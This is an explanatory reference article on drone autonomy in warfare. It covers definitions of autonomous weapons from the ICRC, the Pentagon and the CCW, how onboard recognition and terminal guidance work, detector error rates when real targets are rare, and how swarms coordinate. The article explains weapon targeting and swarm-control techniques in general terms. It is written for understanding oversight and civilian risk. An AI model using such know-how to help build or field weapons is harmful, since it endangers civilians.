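# Autonomous drone swarms in military and criminal use: remote piloting, self-direction and oversight

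## Remotely piloted, assisted and self-directed drones

A drone is an aircraft with no crew on board. Armed forces and some non-state armed groups use drones to drop munitions or to fly into a target and explode. In most attacks, a person steers the drone remotely while watching video from its camera. Software increasingly does some of the steering, and in a few reported cases it has also chosen the target. Most law and policy on autonomous weapons is concerned with this choice of target. A soldier who picks out a particular truck makes a different kind of decision from one who specifies a type of truck and an area to search, even if both use the same model of drone.

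A person steers a *remotely piloted drone* over a radio or cable link, up to and including the strike. An *assisted drone* performs some tasks itself, such as following a vehicle that a person has chosen. A *self-directed drone*, once launched, selects a target and strikes it without further human input; an armed one is an autonomous weapon. *Target selection* here means determining which particular object or person the drone will strike. When a machine selects the target, a close enough match between sensor readings and a stored description can trigger the attack without anything resembling deliberation.

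### The functions of a drone attack

A drone attack involves several tasks: flying (keeping the aircraft stable), navigating (working out where it is and where to go next), searching for possible targets, recognising what they are, selecting one and striking it. Using more than one drone also requires coordinating, which means keeping the drones out of each other's way and dividing the work among them. Engineers can automate any of these tasks and leave the rest to people.

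According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the developers of Russia's Tyuvik, a light attack drone, say it strikes "autonomously" and has an autopilot that needs neither satellite positioning nor contact with a pilot. But operators select the target first, so only flying, navigating and striking are automated. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, also automated target selection, detecting enemy radar emitters and attacking them. It did this decades before a small drone's camera could be expected to pick out a tank, because a working radar broadcasts a signal that is comparatively easy to recognize.

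Coordination can also be automated separately. Ukrainian drone crews use an application within Delta, the country's battlefield management software, to plan missions and avoid friendly fire, while pilots still fly the drones and choose what to attack.

The boundary between recognising a target and selecting it is the hardest to keep clear. Recognition software produces a result such as "this is probably a tank". If an operator sees that result and decides whether to attack, a person has selected the target. If the software attacks whenever its confidence passes a set threshold, the threshold is the selection rule, and the same recognition program has become part of an autonomous weapon, even though the drone itself may have changed very little.

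A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard, interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, called the current state "task-level autonomy", meaning automatic tracking, help with navigation, locking on to an image, and terminal guidance (automatic steering over the last stretch of flight towards a chosen target). A claim that a drone is "autonomous" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which functions are automated. Sellers have some reason to omit this detail, since defence contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

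### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses a broad definition: an autonomous weapon is one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, it applies force when information from its sensors (heat, movement, shape, weight or a radio signal) matches a generalised "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where.

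A weapon can meet this definition without using artificial intelligence. Mines qualify, as do certain loitering munitions (drones that circle over an area before attacking) and the close-in guns that automatically shoot down incoming missiles. A weapon does not qualify just because it can navigate autonomously or lock on to a target that someone has already defined.

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses almost the same core definition. Its glossary calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, decide when to fire and home in on them.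 A specific target group must be a discrete set, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so an operator who orders a drone to attack any tank of a given model has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that wording to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year afterwards, as *Defining Autonomy* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December 2026, so the 2023 definitions are still the public ones.

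States have also been working on a shared description of autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on the subject. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) kept a running draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). Its December version describes a LAWS as a "functionally integrated combination" of weaponry and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Such a "combination" could include a weapon whose target-selection component is outside the drone.

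Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* records the objection that the word "lethal" describes an effect of using a weapon, not a characteristic of the weapon. The Chair kept the word and proposed another paragraph, under which a system capable of killing would still count even if used only to damage objects. The negotiators kept revising that paragraph during the same week.

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a later version of the December draft, dated 5 June 2026, and further suggestions from the Chair as late as 31 August. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its Chair's statement in a United Nations transcript. The agreed wording may differ in detail from the December draft.

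Landmines are the clearest example of a weapon that these approaches treat differently. A mine goes off when something of roughly the right weight or shape disturbs it, and nobody decides at that moment what it will hit. The ICRC therefore considers it an unsophisticated autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 excludes mines from its scope. It is less clear whether the CCW draft covers them, because one could argue that a simple contact mine does not "identify" anything.

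A homing munition that locks on only after launch is a case closer to drones. The Department of Defense classes it as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximise the chance that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are those an operator selected. Under the ICRC's test, the same munition is arguably autonomous, because a sensor match determines which object it hits and the seeker may be unable to distinguish the tank the operator selected from the one beside it. The ICRC's exemption for "pre-defined" targets might cover the munition, depending on how broadly "pre-defined" is interpreted.

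Differences like these help explain why well-informed people disagree about whether autonomous weapons exist yet. The ICRC treats them as already in use. Euromaidan Press, after more than a dozen interviews with developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts, reported that fully autonomous weapons do not exist. CSIS takes both positions in one paper. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, with Russia's V2U coming closest, but also that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

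Much of the conflict comes from confusing whether a drone selects its own targets with how reliably it does so. The developers mostly mean a drone that can do the whole job reliably on a cluttered battlefield, but neither the ICRC's definition nor the Pentagon's requires this. A drone that selects its own targets badly is still an autonomous weapon, and it is probably a greater concern for oversight than one that selects them well.

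### In, on and out of the loop

Public discussion often uses different terms, based on a "loop" of decisions. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, it attacks unless a person steps in. With the human *out of* the loop, nobody can step in after activation. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous" and "on the loop" to its term "operator-supervised autonomous".

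Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator is watching and can abort the attack. An official who says that a human is "on the loop" is therefore acknowledging that the machine selects the targets.

US policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase never appeared in Defense Department policy. The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a looser standard that depends on context.

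The same drone can also move between these positions. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. Yet according to Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final call once the drone has found a possible target, which puts the human in the loop. Examining the airframe would not show which description applies at a given time, because that depends partly on software settings and orders. An operator on the loop also needs a working connection and enough time to react. If jamming (radio interference that breaks the control link or satellite positioning) cuts the connection, the supervisor is out of the loop, regardless of the operating procedures.

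### The pilot link and the choice of target

Whether a drone has a link to a pilot is a separate question from who selects its target, though people often confuse the two. A drone with no link may still be attacking a target that a person chose. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 Ukrainian attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could carry on after losing the radio signal. Conversely, a ship's automatic defensive gun can select each incoming missile itself even with an operator connected to it the whole time.

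The table applies both questions to five kinds of armed drone. The last column uses the core test that the ICRC and the Pentagon share.

| Drone | Link to a pilot at the moment of the strike | Who selects the target | Class | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drone (a small first-person-view drone flown through its own camera picture) | Yes, by radio, unless jamming breaks it | The pilot | Remotely piloted | No |
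| Fibre-optic drone | Yes, by a thin cable that radio jamming does not affect | The pilot | Remotely piloted | No |
| Drone that locks on to a target its pilot chose | Not needed after lock-on | The pilot, before lock-on | Assisted | No |
| Drone sent to fixed coordinates | Not needed | Whoever chose the coordinates, usually before launch | Assisted | No |
| Drone told to find any object of a given type | Not needed | The drone, when its sensors find a match | Self-directed | Yes |

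The first two rows differ only in how the link works. Fibre-optic drones spread at the front partly because they overcame jamming without any new autonomy. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian developers adopting them alongside machine vision, likely to avoid waiting for machine vision to mature. A drone's resistance to jamming is therefore poor evidence that it selects its own targets.

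A drone can miss its target even after locking on. Combat footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock on to an armoured vehicle, veer off at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. This was still an assisted drone, because a drone's class depends on who chose the target, whether or not the machine hits it.

The fixed-coordinates row probably covers a very large number of weapons. In their basic form, the Shahed-type drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities fly to coordinates that a person entered beforehand. CSIS puts the number launched at about 5,300 in October 2025 alone. No pilot steers such a drone in its last minutes, but it is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decided where it would strike. This classification does not mean that the drones are used responsibly. A drone hits whatever is at the coordinates when it arrives, including people who were not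 there at launch, and a person can deliberately choose the coordinates of an apartment block.

The line between the last two rows is not always clear. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends drones against a particular formation of tanks, spotted 20 minutes earlier. At launch, the formation is a specific target group that a person has selected. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, they could be completing the commander's selection or making their own. The directive does not specify how tightly bounded a target group must be or how long a selection lasts. The drones seem to be making their own selection once the vehicles they find have only their type in common with those the commander chose. Others could reasonably draw the line elsewhere, for instance at the edge of the area the commander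 named.

A *swarm* is several drones that divide a task among themselves and exchange information or react to one another. A *salvo* is many drones that are launched together but do not coordinate in flight.

Coordination raises another difficulty because target selection may happen outside any individual drone. CSIS argues that current readings of the US definition focus too much on the munition. Software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike can "select and engage" in the directive's sense, even if each drone only flies to the coordinates it receives. On this view, the software is itself the autonomous weapon, or at least the decisive part of one.

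If a program picks a building and sends a drone there with nobody reviewing the choice, the drone's hardware alone would put it in the fourth row of the table, even though no person selected the target. The ICRC draws its boundary differently and leaves computer tools that aid human decisions outside its analysis. That works as long as the tools are only aids. The safest way to use the table is to ask who selected the target, considering the whole process from the first sensor to the strike and treating the drone as one part of it.

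### Consequences for control, attribution and regulation

When a person selects the target, the legal judgement concerns a particular object or place. The ICRC argues that when the drone selects it, the user has to judge in advance every strike that might follow, anywhere in the area and at any time while the weapon is active. Part of that time may be an *unobserved interval*, the time between the last human decision and the strike when nobody can see or stop the drone. This interval may last seconds for a drone that locks on shortly before impact, but could be much longer for one that searches for a type of object.

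Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and, separately, whether a state is legally responsible for it. A pilot who steered a drone into a building made an identifiable choice to hit it. With a self-directed drone, investigators would have to trace the attack back to whoever set the target profile and launched the drone, and even then, legal responsibility may be unclear. In the case of the scattered tanks, according to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how command responsibility would apply to the officer who approved the original target.

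A rule about autonomous weapons binds only the weapons its definition covers. A treaty limited to self-directed drones would not cover most of the drones now in combat, including the fibre-optic and fixed-coordinate kinds. No such treaty is under negotiation in the CCW. Its November 2026 review conference ended without a mandate to draft one, amid US and Russian opposition, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

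## How a drone finds and strikes a target without a pilot

Both sides in Ukraine have moved parts of the pilot's job onto the drone, mainly because of radio jamming. An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying the camera picture back. If interference drowns out either link, the pilot can no longer steer accurately. Satellite positioning is also vulnerable because its signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. The last few seconds are often the hardest, because a drone that descends behind trees or buildings can lose radio contact when a small steering error is enough to miss.

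A drone with onboard guidance software can finish an attack after it loses contact with its pilot. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian FPV team between late 2024 and early 2025, described standard FPV drones as "highly susceptible to electronic-warfare jamming". The defence journalist Axe (2026), who quotes Jajcay in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, argues that terminal guidance has largely solved this problem since then.

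Even without jamming, Ukraine would have reasons to use onboard guidance. A pilot usually steers one drone at a time, Ukraine is short of soldiers, and Russian units hunt drone pilots. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that autonomous weapons could let one operator control strikes on several targets at once. A fibre-optic cable gets around jamming but doesn't ease the shortage of pilots.

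### The figure of 10,000 drones a month

Accounts of jamming often cite a loss of about 10,000 Ukrainian drones a month. The figure comes from *Meatgrinder*, a May 2023 report by Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Watling and Reynolds gave less detail about it than later retellings suggest. Citing three interviews, they wrote that Russian interference with navigation was "contributing to" a loss rate of approximately 10,000 a month. They did not say how many of those drones were lost to jamming and how many to gunfire, crashes or other causes, or whether the count included drones that crews had expected to use up in an attack.

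The Week (2023), an Indian magazine, reported days later that Russia was "taking down" about 10,000 drones a month, and credited a dense network of electronic warfare systems with neutralising them. The magazine treated electronic warfare as the whole explanation, when it was only one cause of the losses. The figure, from early 2023, is also a poor guide to current losses because Ukraine now builds millions of FPV drones a year, according to Axe. It is still reasonable evidence that Ukraine was losing drones very quickly by then and that jamming was an important cause.

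### From camera picture to strike

A drone goes from a camera picture to a strike in roughly five steps. Products may merge some of these steps into one program, but it helps to consider them separately because each fails in a different way.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating position | Camera pictures, motion-sensor readings, stored images of the terrain | An estimate of where the drone is |
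| Detecting objects | A camera picture | Boxes around the parts that may contain an object |
| Assigning a category | The contents of each box | A label such as "truck" and a confidence score |
| Tracking | One chosen box and the pictures that follow | The object's place in each new picture |
| Terminal guidance | The object's place in the picture | Steering commands |

Without satellite positioning, software can estimate a drone's position by measuring how the ground shifts between one picture and the next and adding up the movements. Each measurement is slightly off and the errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts. To correct it, the software matches the current picture against stored images of the area. Vermeer, a company that makes drones for Ukraine, does this with a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples), its chief executive told Euromaidan Press. Matching works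 badly over water or large uniform fields, and snow can hide the landmarks in the stored images. If a commander restricts a self-directed drone to a certain area, an error in its estimated position can take it outside that area.

**Detecting objects.** A detector is a program trained on many pictures in which people have marked the objects of interest. It can miss an object or draw a box around something irrelevant. A programmer with the National Guard told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly once a target covers only a few pixels. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, the Institute for the Study of War reported. With equipment like that, a pilot needs a working link to fly the drone fairly close to the target before the software can help.

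**Assigning a category.** Most detectors produce the label together with the box around the object, plus a score for how strongly the picture matches what the program learned. Developers discard anything below a chosen score. A score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes in similar conditions, though people tend to read it that way regardless. In an unfamiliar place, a program can give a wrong label a high score. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a Ukrainian drone unit, said that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake puddles with a metallic sheen for vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*.

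Even when a drone correctly identifies a van, its camera usually cannot show whether the van is carrying ammunition or a family. The legal duty to verify a target depends on facts of that kind.

**Tracking.** Once the tracker has a box, it searches each new picture for the same object. The object may turn, pass behind smoke or drive close to a similar vehicle. The tracker can then lose it, or start following the background or the wrong vehicle. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Mechanized Brigade, whose unit had tested such software, told Euromaidan Press in 2025 that it worked poorly with moving targets, such as a vehicle on uneven ground.

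In the final step, called terminal guidance, the drone steers by the object's position in the picture. If the object drifts left, the drone turns left, and it repeats this correction many times a second until impact. A processing delay can cause a miss, especially when the target is moving. This step doesn't check whether the object is the right target, so if the earlier steps select a school bus instead of a tank, the drone will steer into the bus just as precisely.

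### Where following becomes choosing

An assisted drone becomes self-directed when its software, instead of a pilot, chooses which object the tracker follows. This is a smaller step than the public debate often assumes. Although it is hard to build a detector reliable enough to trust with that choice, it is easy to let an unreliable one make it, and a force that already has assisted drones has most of what it would need. Such a force would therefore keep a person making the choice mainly for reasons of reliability, law and policy.

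A drone may also select its own target after a pilot has chosen one. Suppose a pilot marks a truck, the link drops, and the truck disappears under some trees. The drone could break off or fly on to where it last detected the truck. It could also run the detector again and lock on to the best match, which might be a different truck. If so, the software has arguably selected the target, even if the operators would call the drone assisted. Anyone reviewing such a weapon would need to ask what it does after it loses its target, because the term "lock-on" does not specify this.

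### Recognition errors when real targets are rare

The share of a detector's detections that are correct depends heavily on how common valid targets are among the objects it views. Suppose a drone's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 20 are valid targets, and the detector flags 90% of the valid targets and 2% of everything else. It flags 18 valid targets and about 20 other objects, so about 48% of its roughly 38 detections are correct.

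Now keep the detector exactly as it is and change the surroundings:

| Valid targets among 1,000 objects | Correct detections | False detections | Share of detections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 16 | about 92% |
| 20 | 18 | about 20 | about 48% |
| 2 | about 2 | about 20 | about 8% |

Suppose *p* is the share of objects that are valid targets, *d* is the share of valid targets that the detector flags, and *f* is the share of other objects that it flags. The share of detections that are correct is then *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Statisticians call this share *precision* and call *d* *recall*. When *p* is small, *f*(1 − *p*) can be much larger than *dp* even if *f* is low, so most detections are false alarms.

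A stretch of front line that civilians have left may resemble the first row, because most vehicles there belong to one army or the other, though telling friend from enemy is a separate problem. A city looks more like the second or third row, because nearly everything in view is civilian. The detector's results in a city would probably be worse than the table suggests, since *f* is also likely to rise. Delivery vans, buses and construction machinery are easier to mistake for military vehicles than bushes are. If the detector in the middle row flagged 5% of the other objects instead of 2%, it would produce 49 false detections, and about 27% of its detections would be right.

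The usual way to reduce false flags is to raise the threshold, so the program reports only its most confident matches. Suppose this cut the false-flag rate to 0.5% but also cut the share of valid targets found to 70%. The detector would then produce 14 correct detections and about 5 false ones, so about 74% would be right, but it would miss 6 of the 20 targets. A commander who worries mainly about letting targets escape has a reason to choose a lower threshold than people living nearby would prefer.

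A true accuracy figure can mislead a buyer. In the middle row, the detector handles about 978 of the 1,000 objects correctly, but about 960 of those are objects it correctly ignores. A seller could advertise 98% accuracy even though more than half of the program's alarms are false.

A small attack drone strikes once, so it would not hit all 38 flagged objects. If it picked one at random, it would have slightly worse than even odds of hitting a valid target. Picking the object with the highest score should improve the odds, if higher-scoring labels are more likely to be correct in that setting.

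### Measured performance in unfamiliar conditions

Public tests of recognition software come mostly from civilian research, and none of those below measured an armed drone in flight. They are good evidence of which conditions make recognition less reliable, but weaker evidence of how often a particular weapon would make mistakes. Many report *average precision*, a score from 0 to 100% that rises as a detector finds more of the objects present and falls as it raises more false alarms, so a score of 27% does not mean that 27% of detections are correct.

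In the most relevant test, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) examined whether detectors trained on civilian images could find people and vehicles in military scenes. Their *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 video frames from a private collection, which could not have been in the detectors' training data. The vehicles included T-72 tanks and armoured personnel carriers, and trees or rain partly hid some objects. On the 654 frames filmed from the air, the best score was about 19% without extra training and about 27% after extra training on civilian drone footage from Chinese cities.

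The detectors did worst on small objects seen from the air, which is what a searching drone's camera mostly picks up. None reached 10% on a stricter version of the score that requires a closer fit between box and object. This version somewhat exaggerates the failure, because a box that left out a tank's gun barrel could lose marks, while Liezenga and colleagues point out that finding the tank may be what matters in an operation. An army would also normally train the detectors on its own military footage, so the low scores apply best to someone who uses free software unchanged. They conclude that training on military data is still crucial.

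Poor light and bad weather can impair detection as much as unfamiliar vehicles can. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), both at Flower Mound High School, tested how well three detectors of different design found people in drone pictures from two search-and-rescue collections. In good conditions, the detectors found between 75% and 89% of the people. The researchers then altered the pictures to imitate nine conditions, including smoke, dust, rain and low light, at three levels of severity. They fixed each detector's threshold beforehand, as a crew would have to before a mission.

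At the darkest simulated level, equal to a dim dusk, all three detectors found nobody in either collection. On real night photographs, one detector found 2 of 759 people, although those were city scenes and part of the failure probably comes from the change of setting. Retraining on darkened pictures raised the share found at the darkest simulated level to between 6% and 19%, but on the real night photographs that detector found 4 people instead of 2. Thermal cameras do not depend on daylight, but good ones are expensive, and a force that expects to lose its drones has a reason to economise on them.

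Glare raised one detector's false alarms from 33 to 655 and cut its precision from 97% to 51%. For an armed drone, a false alarm could well be worse than missing a person, because it may lead to a strike. One detector still found 86% of the people in one dataset under heavy simulated rain but none of them in low light, so a buyer would learn very little from a single average for "bad weather".

Vinaykumar and Kamasani also point out that when a detector misses people, the operator's screen shows an ordinary picture without boxes, just as it would if nobody were there. An operator who reviews the detections can reject a false one, but has little chance of noticing a group of civilians beside the target if the software has not marked them and the operator has come to rely on the marks.

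Camouflage can also make a target harder to identify. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle and tested it on seven of those types. It scored 86.6 out of 100 without camouflage and 56.8 with it. Further training with artificially camouflaged images recovered 13 of the about 30 points lost. The detector mainly had trouble telling one type from another, so the result matters most for a weapon instructed to strike a particular type. The photographs were mostly close-ups from ground level in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, and detecting vehicles from above and at a distance, as a drone would, is a different and probably harder task.

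A drone's detector can perform worse in a new location, even in good weather and when nobody is hiding the targets. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to regional differences in roads, buildings, vehicle types, lighting and camera angle. In *SULAND v2* (2026), a test of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, every detector lost accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but the losses varied widely, and the most robust detector fell only from 88% to 80%. Fog can cause false detections as well as missed ones because it blurs objects into their background when seen from high up, according to *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025).

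A detector's test results apply mainly to the place, season and camera used in the test. Success over Ukrainian farmland in July is weak evidence that the detector will work in a Ukrainian town in January, and even weaker evidence that it will work in a city on another continent.

### The spread of assisted drones in Ukraine

Both armies began concentrating on this kind of image recognition in about mid-2023, and the early results were poor. Viktor Sakharchuk, who runs the Ukrainian company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine came in March 2024 and that interest had collapsed by June. He blamed a company that sold cheap guidance kits without training the soldiers who bought them. Twist Robotics also makes guidance systems, so he was partly judging a competitor, but other people in the same report also describe soldiers who paid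 for upgrades and gave up on them.

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine had yet used drones with AI or machine learning at scale. After almost two years of testing, one Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but small quadcopters struggled to get within range of a target and then home in on a moving one. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's Artificial Intelligence Committee, told Euromaidan Press that fibre-optic drones had proved far more effective than AI-based targeting.

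That judgement is now out of date. According to Axe, short-range FPV drones were the first to get AI targeting on a large scale, beginning in 2025. This may be consistent with the Institute for the Study of War's assessment, since the spread may have come mostly in the second half of the year. The institute was also assessing a broader and more ambitious group of technologies than terminal guidance alone.

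Fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026. They attack targets well behind the front, up to about 150 miles (240 km) from the contested ground, according to Axe. Ukraine produces tens of thousands of them a year, and in the spring of 2026 those with AI targeting began hitting Russian supply convoys relentlessly, in Axe's account. One of them is the Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt founded as Swift Beat, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

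Some middle-strike drones are still connected to their operators when they finish an attack. Farrell (2026) reports in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* that the Zozulia, a heavy attack drone that a Ukrainian regiment launches in the south, takes its orders from a control room by satellite internet. *Як українські дрони душать логістику Росії та що це означає для фронту* (2026), an analysis in the Ukrainian weekly Український тиждень, reports more than a thousand confirmed middle-range strikes within a year. That total covers the whole campaign, with no separate figure for drones that used AI guidance.

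Most of this growth appears to be in assisted drones. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still had to determine the target before the drone could pursue it. *Это вопрос времени* (24 Канал, June 2026), a Ukrainian news report, described middle-strike drones as hitting equipment without constant operator input, but noted that their developers called this autonomy partial. In a few reported attacks, the drone may have picked the target itself. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported that by October 2026 both sides were using AI-powered drones and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as the following year.

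The move to longer ranges also makes a detector's alarms less trustworthy. Close to the front, a vehicle on a track is very likely to be military, but on a highway through occupied territory, supply trucks share the road with civilian traffic, so *p* falls. As long as a person picks the vehicle, that person can make up for some of this. If the same drones began to choose their own targets, they would do so in a harder setting than the one in which FPV drones first used the technology.

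### Claims about hit rates

There seem to be no reliable public figures on how often assisted drones hit the targets their pilots chose. Companies offer numbers, but these often measure something else. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its software could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty, and demonstrated this on a computer with pictures of combat vehicles. The percentages on the screen were confidence scores, which do not measure how many vehicles the software missed or how many civilian ones it would have flagged. A strike can also fail after a correct identification.

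An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, however, told the same outlet that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly failed to detect targets that human pilots could spot, even though developers had trained the software on plenty of footage of Russian tanks. Volkov said in 2025 that the software was most useful when a target was already burning and clearly visible. Soldiers like these have less commercial interest in the software than a company selling it, but they were describing particular versions of a fast-changing product, and neither gave figures.

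Strike videos cannot establish how often the drones hit their targets, because units have much more reason to publish hits than misses. The thousand confirmed strikes cannot establish it either, since a hit rate also requires the number of drones launched. In September 2026, *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) still described middle-strike drones as effective on some of the most intense parts of the front. That is believable, but an army can get such results from a weapon that misses often if the weapon is cheap and plentiful. The important figure for civilians near the target is how often the drone hits something else, and a campaign's military success is very weak evidence of that.

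## How several drones act as a swarm

Drones in a swarm coordinate with each other, but a person may still assign all their targets, even when the coordination is close. A drone flying alone, with no contact with other drones, may find, select and strike a target itself. Reports of "autonomous swarms" often confuse coordination with target selection, and the phrase can mean only that several drones keep a safe distance from each other.

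### Three ways to organise a group

Designers can organise a group of drones around a central controller, around a leader that the others follow, or with no drone in charge. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) expect real systems to mix these arrangements.

| | Central controller | Leader with followers | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
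| Information shared | Each drone reports to the controller, which sends back individual orders | The leader sends the followers its position or their instructions | Each drone exchanges positions, headings or offers to take a task with its neighbours |
| Loss of an ordinary drone | The controller can give its task to another drone | The leader may reassign the task, if it can do more than fly in front | The neighbours adjust |
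| Loss of the most important drone or link | The whole group may fail | The followers lose their guide | No single drone is essential, but broken links can split the group |
| Where a person can intervene | At the controller, down to the orders for one drone | Through the leader | By sending a new goal or limit to the whole group |

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare central control to air traffic control, in which pilots coordinate through the tower rather than with each other. The controller is usually one of the drones, and losing it could cripple the group. Designers can let another drone take over if it has the necessary capabilities.

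A leader that also plans routes and assigns tasks is hard to distinguish from a central controller, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli would classify any group with a single leader as centrally controlled. A larger group can have several leaders, each with a few followers. Losing one leader then affects only part of the group, but orders take longer to reach everyone as the group grows.

Decentralised drones can work with very little communication. They may even coordinate without radio messages by observing their neighbours, as fish in a school do. This makes them hard to disrupt but also hard to call back. A single message to a central controller can stop an attack if it gets through, but in a decentralised group the message has to reach every drone, directly or through the others. If the drones have no radio contact with anyone, they may go unobserved from launch.

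Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rate central control as more predictable but less resilient than decentralised control. They based these judgements on interviews and earlier research, not flight tests.

An observer may not be able to tell whether a swarm is steering itself. In a test of the flocking method *GO-Flock* (2025), six real drones and three virtual ones flew through a simulated forest. One workstation on the ground did all the computing and sent the real drones their commands, though the drones might have looked like a flock steering itself. An inspector would therefore need to find out where the coordination program runs, as well as what rules it contains.

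### Flocking and averaging

The best-known rules for moving as a group come from computer animation. *Flocks, Herds, and Schools* (Reynolds, 1987) describes a way to animate a flock of birds without scripting each bird's path. An Ohio State University textbook explains that each simulated bird in the model follows three rules. *Separation* steers it away from flockmates that are too close, *alignment* turns it towards their average heading, and *cohesion* moves it towards their average position.

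Each bird responds only to those nearby, so it needs no information about the whole flock. The birds would collide if they followed only the cohesion rule and scatter if they followed only the separation rule. None of the rules specifies a destination, so drone designers have to add one. The rules don't specify a target either, and a group of armed drones could fly in formation even if none of them could recognise a tank.

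Drones also need to agree on numbers, such as a common height or speed. A textbook method is for each drone to move its own value towards its neighbours' values, over and over:

*x*ᵢ(next) = *x*ᵢ + *e* × sum(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the drone's own value, each *x*ⱼ is a neighbour's value, and *e* sets how far the drone moves at each step. Suppose drones A, B and C fly in a line, so that A and C can communicate only with B. Their heights above some agreed level are 0, 6 and 12 metres, and *e* is 1/3. A moves up by a third of its difference from B, from 0 to 2. C moves down from 12 to 10. B stays at 6 because its differences from A and C cancel out.

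| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 6 | 6.1 |

The drones converge on 6, the average of their starting values, although none of them gave an order or calculated that average.

*Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) sets out a general theory of such rules, covering failed links, failed members and delays. In the three-drone example, if the link between B and C breaks before the first step, A and B settle on 3 while C stays at 12. Because A and B agree, their values don't show that the group has split.

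If drone A instead develops a fault and keeps sending 0 whatever it receives, drones B and C gradually move to 0 as well. A designer can deliberately make one drone a leader in the same way, by having it send its value but ignore the replies. A decentralised group and a leader with followers may therefore differ by one setting on one drone.

### Dividing up the work

The drones in a swarm also have to divide up tasks, and one common method resembles an auction. The software announces a task, such as photographing a bridge, and each drone calculates how demanding the task would be for it, given its distance, battery and equipment. It sends the result to the others as a bid, and the lowest bidder gets the task. The drones can repeat the auction if something changes, for example if the winner's battery runs low.

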